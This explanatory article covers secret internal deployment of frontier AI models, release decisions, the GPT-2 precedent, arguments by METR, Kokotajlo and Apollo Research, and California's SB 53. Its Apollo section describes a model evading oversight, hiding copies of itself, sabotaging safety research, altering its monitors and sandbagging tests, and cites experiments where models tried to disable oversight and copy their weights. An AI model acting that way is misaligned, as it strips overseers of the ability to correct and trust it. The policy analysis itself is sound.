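# Secret frontier AI development: why companies hold models back, who decides on release, and how institutions respond

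## What is kept secret, and why

Frontier AI models are general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the company that builds a model is always its first user. Its staff test and use the model for weeks or months before customers can, sometimes before anyone outside the company knows it exists. Researchers call this internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the evaluation group Apollo Research, defines it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". The internal-external gap is the difference between a company's best internal model and its best generally available one, measured in months or in capability.

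The gap matters more as companies hand their own research to their models. By May 2026, Claude, Anthropic's family of models, was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, models would design and train their successors without human involvement. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that point. But as Kwon and Casper (2026) observe in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, what a company does internally with its best model already affects which models everyone else gets later, and when.

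### From training to general release

The first and longest phase of training a model is pretraining, in which computers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, reason at length and refuse certain requests. In internal testing, staff then measure what the model can do, look for dangerous abilities and try to provoke bad behaviour. The company may start using the model internally while tests continue, because its own engineers want the better tool as soon as it works.

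The model a company uses internally often differs slightly from the one its customers will get. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request and which companies use for research. An internal model may also have permission to read private code, run programs on company servers or launch training runs, none of which a chatbot on a public website can do.

Some models then get a restricted release to a limited set of vetted outside organisations. In a general release, any customer or member of the public can use the model, and the developer usually publishes a system card, a document that reports the model's capabilities, tests and risks. Most companies still keep the weights on their own servers and sell only access. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download and alter them.

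The time companies keep models private before release varies widely. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spent months inside their companies first, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post for the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck gives two longer examples from OpenAI. The company finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, its first model trained to reason at length, secret for ten months. By 2026, he thought competition had shortened the wait. He estimated, without much confidence, that an insider's private knowledge was worth about two and a half months of foresight, which was close to the median estimate of the company staff he asked. That same year, however, Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for four months and still had not made it generally available.

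### Four things that can be secret

A company can hide **the existence of a new model**. Anthropic notes that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", because the chips and electricity they use serve many other purposes. Releasing a model produces user reports, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use produces no such signals, so outsiders have to guess whether a new model exists. In September 2026 the programmer Willison (2026) saw that a chart of AI spending per researcher at OpenAI climbed steeply from late July, and guessed that staff had just gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

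**Capability.** People may know that a model exists without knowing what it can do. A developer can also publish test results for a model it withholds, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview a month after internal use began.

**Method.** Companies keep secret how they made a model, including its training data, its algorithms and above all its weights, which are in effect the model. Some of this knowledge stays inside a company for a long time. According to Buck, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws before Google DeepMind published them. These are rules for dividing a computing budget between model size and the amount of training data.

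**Discoveries.** A company may also have good reason to keep its model's discoveries secret. In the first weeks of its restricted release, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software. Each flaw is dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix. A public fix can also reveal the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, used public Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

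### Thresholds and safety frameworks

Frontier companies have promised to act when their models become dangerous in particular ways. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company or government says new precautions are needed, such as being able to find and exploit software flaws as well as a professional, or to give real help to someone building a biological weapon. A safety framework is a company's published policy tying such thresholds to safeguards; Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy. Generally, the company sets the thresholds in advance and tests each new model against them. If a model crosses one, the company commits to having certain protections in place, such as stronger security around the weights or filters on what users can ask.

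The developer sets the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result. Outsiders usually learn the outcome from the system card. Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January, finds in February that it has crossed the threshold for cyberattacks, gives it to staff in March and releases it in July. The ability has existed for half a year by the time the public reads about it. If the developer had never released the model, it might not have published a system card.

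The developer may be late to notice too. Tests show only what testers manage to draw out of a model, and Buck recalls that ChatGPT's success surprised even the people who built it. Internal systems also change without the version numbers that customers demand. Engineers keep training them, connect them to new tools and let them call other models, so Kwon and Casper argue that there is no natural point to test them again. For such reasons, Stix and colleagues urged companies in April 2025 to extend their frameworks explicitly to internal deployment, and to check models before internal use for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend.

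### Commercial advantage, theft and misuse

Trade secrecy is the oldest motive, and it is not specific to AI. In his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom explains that an idea costs a lot to find and little to copy, so a firm that cannot keep it exclusive for a while may never recover what it spent. In AI, the period of exclusivity tends to start running out at release. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which one company releases a more advanced model, then rivals work out how it was made and catch up. One of their methods is distillation, the training of a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is hard to do if the stronger model is never released. But a company has to sell something to earn revenue, and Bostrom adds that talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish.

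The fear of theft concerns a model's weights in particular. Training a frontier model is enormously expensive, but copying the finished file costs almost nothing, and the thief can then remove the safeguards. Rival companies, criminals and foreign states all have a motive to steal the weights, and a spy who doesn't know a model exists is less likely to look for it. The risk of theft justifies keeping quiet about where a model is and how it works, and limiting which employees can access it. It is a weaker argument against general release, because customers who use a model through the company's servers never receive the weights.

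Misuse is a more direct reason to withhold a model. Users can "jailbreak" a model by rephrasing a request until it gives help it should refuse, and with a strong enough model a single success might do unacceptable harm. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported this worry among staff at both companies. Withholding gives defenders time to use the model first. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber capabilities by six to seven months, which is a rough guide to how much time they have. Withholding might lengthen that gap, since open-weight developers probably rely on distillation from released models. AI Futures Notes' mid-2026 essay *Beware delaying public deployment* grants that delay lowers the risk of misuse in the near term but doubts that it does so over years, since society has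 less practice at coping when capability arrives in large jumps.

### GPT-2

OpenAI made the misuse argument in public in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2. It had trained the 1.5-billion-weight model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and the model could write a page or more of coherent prose. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the harms OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, and the mass production of abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI released a much smaller version and held back the full model, the dataset and the training code. Of the four kinds of secret, GPT-2 involved only method, and OpenAI announced the model's existence and abilities on the same day.

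Academic reaction to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 was largely hostile. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, recorded complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to create media hype. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong.

OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, each version larger than the last. The company's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) says the pauses gave time to study risks and benefits. A version with 355 million weights came out in May and one with 774 million in August. By then, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It released the full model in November.

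Meanwhile, partners had looked for the feared harms. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. In a Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which was not enough to rely on alone. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

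That outcome does not settle who was right. The caution may have been needless, or GPT-2 may have been too unreliable to be useful to spammers. The second explanation fits OpenAI's expectation that misuse would become more likely as such models improved. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the exercise differently, telling MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and would have to create them if none existed. Clark later moved to Anthropic, where he co-wrote *When AI builds itself*.

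### Bostrom on openness and racing

A developer may also keep its work secret to avoid speeding up its competitors. Bostrom's paper is still the fullest discussion of this motive, though he wrote it when most leading laboratories published their work freely. His central worry is that openness would tighten the race in the last stretch before superintelligent AI, because competitors with the same algorithms and code would differ only in computing power and data.

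In a tight race, the leader can no longer pause for safety work. If making an advanced system controllable took six months of extra work after the rest was finished, a team that did the work would lose its lead to one that skipped it. The leader also cannot accept a safety method that hurts performance, such as one that made the system run a hundred times slower. Having more competitors near the front makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

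But openness makes it harder for a small group to gain control of the future, and it lets outsiders look for mistakes. Bostrom suspects that outside scrutiny helps safety more than capability, because developers get objective feedback about whether a system works but can more easily fool themselves about whether it is safe.

So his verdict depends on what a developer is open about:

| Kind of openness | Bostrom's view | Main reason |
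|---|---|---|
| Safety techniques and risk analysis | Good, if little else leaks with them | Outsiders can check and improve the work |
| Values, goals and governance | Generally good | Builds trust, and lowers the pressure to cut corners |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed | Society can prepare, but rivals may race harder and governments may nationalise |
| Science and source code | Good in the near term, probably harmful late on | Spreads benefits, then tightens the race |

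Timing complicates the last row. A laboratory could publish now and stop when the stakes rise, but a policy of openness isn't a credible promise to share the results if the laboratory can reverse it. Values also matter, because someone who cares mostly about people alive today has more reason to want AI soon, and so to favour openness, than someone who gives future generations equal weight.

Customers who buy access to a model see neither its code nor its weights, so selling access is not openness in Bostrom's sense. But it reveals the model's capabilities, and it can help rivals in a way Bostrom did not discuss, by letting them use the model for their own AI research. AI Futures Notes says this help to rivals is plausibly the biggest downside of public release, but that the benefits outweigh it.

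Any argument that racing justifies secrecy has a weak point, which is that a company with a lead can use it to be cautious but may choose not to. Secrecy also makes it harder for competitors to slow down together. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the incentive to defect quietly from an agreed pause would be "enormous", since whoever carried on in secret could take the lead.

### Why the gap may widen

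In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (December 2026), the podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh Patel argued that a leading company that follows its incentives will release less and less of what it has. He was arguing for a rule that would tie the use of a model in AI research to its public release, but his account of the incentives does not depend on that rule.

One reason to hold a model back is the work needed to release it. The company has to build classifiers that catch dangerous requests, design the product, secure the model on its partners' cloud servers, and deal with lawyers and the press. It also has to train the model in skills that customers want but its own research does not need, such as making slide presentations. This work takes people and computing power away from building the next model. That is tolerable when progress is slow, but when models are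 speeding up research, the company loses much more progress than it used to for each month it spends on a release.

Releasing a model can also carry political risk. Patel thinks AI is a year or two away from doing some white-collar jobs end to end, and that each release might then signal the end of another group of jobs. A company that expected voters or the government to turn on it would be safer continuing its research in secret. Bostrom anticipated part of this argument in 2017, when he noted that openness about capabilities would show a government exactly when and where to intervene if it wanted control.

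Meanwhile, the benefits of release shrink. If reaching superintelligence first is worth far more than next quarter's subscriptions, serving customers becomes secondary. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes a passage in which Patel cites a leaked investor letter from the fund Situational Awareness. The letter estimates that Anthropic itself accounts for roughly a third of the world's Claude use, up from less than a tenth in the first half of the year, and that more than 70% of the company's computing power goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude. These are an investor's estimates for one company. They are consistent with Patel's argument, but a company can use its models heavily in-house without holding them back from the public.

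Buck and Patel mostly disagree about timing. Buck attributes the faster releases companies had been making to competition, and expects releases to slow if one company's models speed up its research enough to put it safely ahead. Patel's forecast also depends on a company being able to do without its customers' money or raise it elsewhere. Neither condition is certain to be met, and competition between close rivals could keep them releasing models for some time.

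Even with no change in the calendar, faster progress widens the gap. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single capability index, and the best score on it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate a company whose internal model is three months ahead of its public one is ahead by

14 × 3/12 = 3.5 points.

At 14 points a year, a three-month delay equals about 3.5 points. That is the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 155.1 in December 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 158.6 twelve weeks later. The difference is modest, since Epoch's margin of error on the later score alone runs from 156.1 to 161.2. If the pace doubles to 28 points a year, a three-month delay would equal 7 points. The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by a similar amount in 2026, 8 points on average, a gap Epoch AI compares to the one between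 GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Patel also expects the delay to lengthen. At the doubled pace, a six-month delay would equal 14 points, or a full year of progress at the old pace.

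## The case against secret development, as made in 2025

In early 2025, METR, Daniel Kokotajlo and Apollo Research each argued that a model can do serious harm while only its developer is using it. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, made the argument in January. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had just co-written the scenario *AI 2027*, made it in a post in April, and Apollo Research made it the same month in the report that defined internal deployment. They largely agreed about the danger but disagreed about whom a developer should tell.

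### Harm before release

In 2025 most company safety frameworks centred on tests shortly before a public launch, and outside evaluators, including METR, had mostly worked the same way. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* compared this to how consumer goods are tested. Manufacturers crash-test cars and check toys for choking hazards before selling them, which is early enough because these products mainly endanger their users.

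A frontier model can hurt people who never use it, even before its release. Criminals or foreign states can steal the weights. Employees can misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons. A model that works as an agent, taking many steps without supervision, may pursue goals that nobody gave it. It might sabotage research, copy its weights to outside computers or recruit human supporters, perhaps even during training. Testing a model just before release is too late to prevent these harms, so METR concluded that testing has to start earlier.

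The risk of theft is also the hardest to end. A company can end the risk from public use by withdrawing the model, and the risk from internal use by cutting off staff access, but thieves can take the weights as long as the weights exist. METR therefore wanted developers to secure their weights before building more powerful models. It asked them to forecast what future models will be able to do, to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and to monitor that use. It also wanted them to publish their policies for managing these risks, and to protect whistleblowers so that outsiders could trust that developers were following those policies.

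METR wanted to keep testing before release, which it called "likely a necessary measure". It granted that keeping a model secret gives some protection, and that a developer need not announce a dangerous ability at once. But it thought the public had a right to prepare. For example, people who know that a private image model can fake any photograph can be more suspicious of photographs.

The reasoning is hard to fault because it requires only that some harm can come before release, but it doesn't establish how much. METR put no probability on theft, staff misuse or rogue agents, all of which depend on how capable the model is and how well the company guards it. Capabilities are also hard to forecast, so a developer may discover a dangerous ability only after training a model that has it, when the model can already be stolen. That makes security the most urgent of METR's demands, since a company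 can improve it without knowing what its next model will do.

### A few dozen people

Kokotajlo worried more about who sees the results of companies' tests than about when the tests are run. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he describes what he thinks would happen if a company built AGI and told almost nobody. He defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.

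Kokotajlo guessed that three to nine months typically passed between the first appearance of a frontier capability and its announcement. GPT-4's delay was in that range, and Stix and colleagues cite an Anthropic employee who said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. But they note that OpenAI had its speech model Voice Engine internally for more than a year before releasing it. Kokotajlo expected company leaders to lengthen the gap once models could automate research, for fear of a public backlash, faster rivals or a government shutdown. Automation would also make the secret easier to keep, since fewer employees would need to know it.

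In such a project, a few dozen people would judge whether the newest models were aligned, meaning that they had the goals and limits their developers intended. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which concerns to act on. For example, they would have to decide whether a well-behaved model only appeared aligned, or whether to accept a weaker model so that its reasoning could be read.

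People can find and fix some alignment failures, but in others the system tries to stop people from noticing. Kokotajlo argued that once models are more capable than their overseers and have broad access, a single failure of the second kind could be catastrophic, and that rushed development would probably produce at least a few. He thought the most likely result was misaligned superhuman systems that the people in charge believed were aligned.

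The step from few overseers to probable failure is the weakest part of the argument. More reviewers help only if reviewers can find the flaw, and Kokotajlo himself wrote that nobody could predict what goals a training process would produce, or measure them afterwards. He noted that SpaceX's Starship rockets kept blowing up even though the company has the laws of physics and detailed simulations to work with. He also tried to estimate the probability of each outcome, but he gave seven probabilities for six outcomes, and they add up to 95%. The claim that failure is "most likely" therefore rests on his judgement.

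He also concludes that even if alignment succeeds, the same few people would command an obedient superhuman workforce, which they could use to take over the US government. They might also give in to smaller temptations, such as asking their models how to avoid a trial for their earlier reckless decisions.

Kokotajlo expected the White House to know about the secret project, even if the company's leaders were megalomaniacs, because a president who first heard of it from a whistleblower might shut it down. If the company had already asked the president for help against Chinese spies, the president would see the whistleblower as a traitor.

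A commenter on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* at the forum LessWrong objected that publicity would not spread power, because someone has to choose the goals of a superintelligent system and whoever does so is in charge. If the company tells the president, the commenter argued, the choice passes to the president, and if it tells everyone, the government notices and takes over. Kokotajlo claimed less for his proposals than this objection assumes. He conceded that "the same tiny group of biased people" would still decide, but hoped that a better-informed public would improve the group's decisions and make a seizure of power less likely.

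### What to disclose

Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because, like Bostrom, he thought it would make the race more competitive. By 2025 he believed that companies were already racing about as hard as they could, so announcing a milestone would hardly speed them up. He also expected China's government to find out anyway. Secrecy would then mainly keep the information from the American public.

He proposed a middle course between publishing the weights and complete secrecy. Company heads would publicly promise not to train AGI in secret. Once their models reached certain scores, companies would post their best internal results on a public leaderboard. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to every model still in internal use. Companies would also publish a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and let employees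 criticise it online without prior approval.

Kokotajlo estimated that such measures would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking safety cases and studying the models. He also endorsed the proposals that he and the policy analyst Dean Ball had made in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*. It came out in 2024, a few weeks after California's governor vetoed the AI bill SB 1047.

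In the comments on *Training AGI in Secret*, a reader asked about rivals other than China, namely other American companies and open-weight developers, which probably can't spy as well as a foreign state. Internal scores, outside access and talkative employees would help these rivals learn which research directions work, raise money and train on the leader's outputs. Another reader replied that this explains why no company would disclose alone, but that a rule for everyone would change the situation. The main question would then be whether companies spend more on safety when their rivals are further behind.

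The first reader accepted that transparency would probably raise spending on safety, but argued that the companies that guard their secrets best may also be the most careful. A disclosure rule would then pass their methods to more reckless companies. The two disagreed less about misuse. A company could filter the requests of ten thousand researchers, limit how much each could use the model, and have people read about one transcript in a thousand.

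Neither reader estimated how much would leak. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, published in July 2026 as a supplement to a scenario about AI policy, did, though its authors said they were not security experts. It estimated that about 67% of algorithmic advances would leak if nearly all research were public and only the weights and some of the data were kept secret. If researchers worked behind a security barrier and auditors issued redacted reports, the share would fall to 47%. Confining the researchers to the site, without outside contact, would cut it to 14%.

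The plan nevertheless favours near-total publicity. It treats bad regulation as a greater danger than covert projects, and it argues that a company has little reason to race to develop a method that its competitors will see at once. However, the plan assumes a deal between the United States and China to limit the pace of AI. Kokotajlo's 2025 proposals came without such a deal, and a leak on that scale would do more harm without one.

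### The Manhattan Project

Kokotajlo's main historical comparison was with the American project to build the atomic bomb. Its leaders hid it from Congress, he wrote, partly because they feared Congress would cut its funding, yet Stalin knew more about it than Congress did. When some physicists worried that the first test would ignite the atmosphere, a small group calculated, argued and decided on everyone's behalf that it was safe. Kokotajlo expected equally serious arguments inside an AGI project, but with "fewer calculations and more speculation".

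The evidence about Congress mostly supports him. According to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, congressional leaders secretly approved $800 million for the bomb, and only seven or eight lawmakers knew about it. When Speaker Rayburn caught one of them talking to a reporter, he appealed to the reporter's patriotism to stop the story.

Robert Patterson (1945), the Under Secretary of War, wrote of "growing restlessness and impatience" among other members, who knew that the project was huge and expensive but could learn nothing official about its nature. They had heard rumours of waste and costly housing. When the Truman Committee, which investigated war spending, decided to visit the plant at Pasco, Washington, the War Department refused.

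Many in Congress, then, knew that the project existed but not what it was for. An AI company could keep the same kind of secret without hiding its data centres or denying that it was training models. It might even find this easier, because it can raise money privately, whereas the bomb's builders depended on Congress for funding. Lawmakers therefore have less chance to question the company through the budget.

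A LessWrong reader suggested that the Manhattan Project's secret reached Moscow but not Congress because some of the project's scientists wanted to prevent any one country from dictating to the rest. Telling Congress would not have done that. At least one Los Alamos physicist gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. If AI researchers reason the same way, they will leak to a foreign rival more readily than to an overseer.

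### Could a company pull far ahead unnoticed?

These arguments assume that a large lead can stay hidden. One commenter on *Training AGI in Secret* doubted this because progress is so predictable. The commenter reasoned that everyone knows developers are working on longer tasks, better memory and fewer invented facts, so a company three to nine months ahead is probably ahead on those. Kokotajlo allowed that a system would also be hard to conceal if it had to learn from millions of customers.

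However, outsiders can know the direction of progress without knowing how far a company has gone. Stix and colleagues point out that big hardware purchases have so far given outsiders some warning. But a company whose models speed up research mainly by improving software can advance rapidly without buying more chips.

Their illustration starts from an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so that after a year a developer needs only a third of the computation to reach the same performance. Suppose an internal model raises the yearly improvement to nine times. The time *t*, in years, that it now takes to make what used to be a year's progress is given by

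9^*t* = 3, so *t* = 1/2.

Stix and colleagues describe this as tripling the rate of algorithmic progress, but only the yearly improvement factor triples, from 3 to 9. Because the gains compound, this doubles the speed, so a year's progress takes six months. Tripling the speed would mean a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 a year, and a year's progress in four months. Even at double speed, Kokotajlo's gap of three to nine months would hide what used to be six to eighteen months of progress.

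The calculation assumes the speed-up it is meant to illustrate. It is uncertain whether software alone can produce that speed-up, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. The secret also would not have to be perfect. Another LessWrong commenter thought that people in the industry and investors already know roughly what is happening, but that everyone else can dismiss it as hype without credible sources to confirm it.

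### A misaligned model in the research team

Apollo's report covers only highly advanced systems with broad abilities, and it counts other AI systems among the possible users of an internally deployed model. Its two main scenarios resemble Kokotajlo's two conclusions, but Stix and colleagues describe the intermediate steps.

The first scenario ends in loss of control, meaning people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. A company tells an advanced model to improve AI research. The model cuts the cost of training to a third, so the developers give it harder work, more computing power and more freedom. Then it runs into ethics reviews, legal delays and people who want to change its goal. It gets more done whenever it quietly works around a rule or secures extra resources, and training rewards it for that, so it gradually develops a habit of gathering power and avoiding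 oversight.

Because the model also works on its successors and on the company's systems, it can hide copies of itself, sabotage safety research or subtly alter the software that monitors it. By the time people discover this, millions of copies may be running throughout the company and its partners.

In April 2025 the evidence for such behaviour came from controlled experiments, in which frontier models had introduced subtle mistakes into their answers, tried to disable oversight and tried to copy what they believed were their weights to outside servers. Stix and colleagues called some of this scheming "incompetent". The experiments showed that models could scheme, but not that doing real research would make scheming a lasting tendency. The scenario also requires developers to keep rewarding a model for dodging rules. Developers could look for rule-dodging and penalise it, though a model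 skilled at scheming would try to hide the evidence.

### Power without witnesses

The other scenario could happen even if the models are aligned. A company whose models do most of its work could enter almost any industry and outcompete firms that rely on people. Regulators might react too slowly, and employees would have less leverage because the company would need fewer of them.

A traditional coup takes many conspirators, but Stix and colleagues imagine one carried out by an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to the next model. They might begin with harmless projects, then use the model to produce persuasive propaganda, exploit people's psychological weaknesses and plan complicated schemes. If the armed forces also depended on AI, the group could hack automated military systems or rely on loyalties they had secretly trained into the models.

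One of the report's footnotes describes a real case on a far smaller scale. At one point, Grok 3, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, reportedly had hidden instructions to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer seemingly confirmed this. Because Grok was a public product, outsiders had a chance to find the instructions, which they would not have had with a model that only xAI's staff could use.

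A coup scenario requires far more than a biased chatbot. It requires models that beat top human experts at persuasion, strategy and hacking, and some versions also require armed forces that have handed important functions to AI. But if those conditions were ever met, secrecy would leave others much less time to react.

### Rules for pathogens, chemicals and pesticides

METR had compared frontier models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which governments control long before anyone uses them. Stix and colleagues examined how American rules for such products work in practice, focusing on three industries where accidents can spread quickly and are hard to reverse.

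| Product | What the developer must do before going to market | What Stix and colleagues borrow for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous pathogens and toxins | Register with the health department before possessing them; submit security, biosafety and incident plans; pass a security assessment by the Attorney General | Plans for emergencies, and security from the start |
| New chemicals | For small-scale research, assess the health risks and warn everyone exposed; for trial sales, satisfy the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the risk is not unreasonable, and state the maximum quantity and number of people | Limits on who may use a model inside the company |
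| New pesticides | Give the EPA the results of earlier toxicity tests and obtain an experimental permit | Tests before internal use |

The pathogen rules are the closest match because they apply to mere possession, and METR argued that possessing a model's weights is already a risk, since they can be stolen. But nobody can list a new model's dangerous abilities, the way a regulator can list dangerous pathogens, until someone has trained and tested the model.

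The chemical rules offer weaker support. A manufacturer that does small-scale research assesses the risks itself and does not have to notify the EPA, which is similar to letting an AI company write and apply its own safety framework. Stix and colleagues also deliberately chose industries in which regulators oversee products before sale, so their examples show that such oversight is workable, but not how common it is. For AI, they found that several existing and proposed laws define "deploy" broadly enough that they might already cover internal use.

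### Checks inside the company

Apollo recommends that an internal team test each new model before staff get access to it. The team would test above all for scheming, because a scheming model could deliberately do badly on the other tests and appear less dangerous than it is. The team would also put safeguards in place and report to an oversight board, which would decide whether the company may use the model at all.

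If the board agreed, it would write a policy on who may use the model and for what. Security researchers might get full access, and sales staff little or none. The company could also limit how much critical code the model writes without human review. Software would monitor for unusual activity and lock out anyone who broke the policy. The board would regularly review how people were using the model.

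Stix and colleagues also want the company to write a system card when internal use begins and give it to selected government agencies and the employees who use the model. Governments and companies would agree in advance on what to do in an emergency, and an independent organisation would run an anonymous channel for whistleblowers. In return for this openness, governments might offer companies energy, land or protection against spies.

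Companies would adopt most of this voluntarily, and the board is a weak point. Stix and colleagues prefer outside experts to employees as board members, but a company may be able to overrule or disband a board it appointed. They cite OpenAI's previous board as an example of this danger. For models that matter to national security, they suggest filling the board with government officials instead.

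Stix and colleagues would give the public only an outline of the safety arrangements, partly to avoid fuelling a race. This is where they differ most from Kokotajlo, because they see informed government agencies as a check on the company, while he expects the White House to help keep the secret. If he is right, a confidential system card could leave the public no safer.

Selective disclosure also lets companies control what outsiders can say. In the 2026 post *Total research transparency would be nice*, someone who had just run a months-long study of loss-of-control risk at AI companies complains that evaluators must justify every piece of information before they can publish it.

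By late 2026, companies had used their best models for months before the public could, as predicted, most clearly with Mythos Preview. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* reported that only a small fraction of qualified alignment researchers had access to the latest models. Kokotajlo had expected companies to hide what those models could do, which proved less accurate, since Anthropic published Mythos Preview's test results. There was no public sign of a lasting loss of control over AI or an AI-assisted seizure of power, the catastrophes that critics of secrecy had warned about.

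## Laws that reach models before release

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, explicitly addresses companies' internal use of their models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, five months after Stix and colleagues examined whether broad legal definitions of "deploy" could cover internal use. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The European Union's AI Act is older and allows much larger fines, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers internal use.

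### Who California's law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training such a model and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million. Legislators raised it, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

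The revenue test works for companies that sell their models. A company funded entirely by investors that kept every model to itself would have no revenue, so it would not have to publish a safety framework or tell the state how it uses its models internally.

The computing test has a different weakness. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the estimate Stix and colleagues used, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train this year will take

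10^26 / 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^25

operations next year, which is well below the threshold. Legislators removed the Attorney General's power to adjust who is covered. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

### What a covered company owes the state

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. Three of the framework's ten topics concern unreleased models. The developer must describe how it reviews risks and safeguards before it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally", how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

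A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model does this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

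California doesn't set capability thresholds or safeguards of its own, so a company with a weak framework can comply. But the state can fine a company that breaks its own framework, which gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary.

The company also has to publish a transparency report on each new frontier model, but only when it deploys the model, which the act defines as making it available to a third party. It doesn't have to report on a model that only its staff use, but it probably does for a restricted release, because the act exempts outside access only when the main purpose of that access is to develop or evaluate the model.

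The company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its models. It does this every three months by default, or on another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing.

The three months between filings is long compared with the usual internal lead. Suppose a company uses a model internally for two and a half months before release, which is about the lead Buck estimated. If internal use starts at a random point between two filings, the office waits a month and a half on average for the first summary that could cover the model. About one time in six, the company releases the model before the office receives that summary.

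Frontier developers, including smaller ones, must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. A model hacking another company, as several did during tests in 2026, would often not qualify.

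Most of what the state learns stays confidential. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and only officials with a specific need to know may read the summaries. The office may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the act contains no similar provision for the summaries. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised annual report covering only incidents. Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

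The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so a secret government project could fall partly outside it.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Confidential reports are only as reliable as the company that writes them, so it matters whether employees can contradict them. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the claim, not proof.

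If the employee sues and shows that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Courts can order temporary relief and award lawyers' fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made the report monthly updates, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report.

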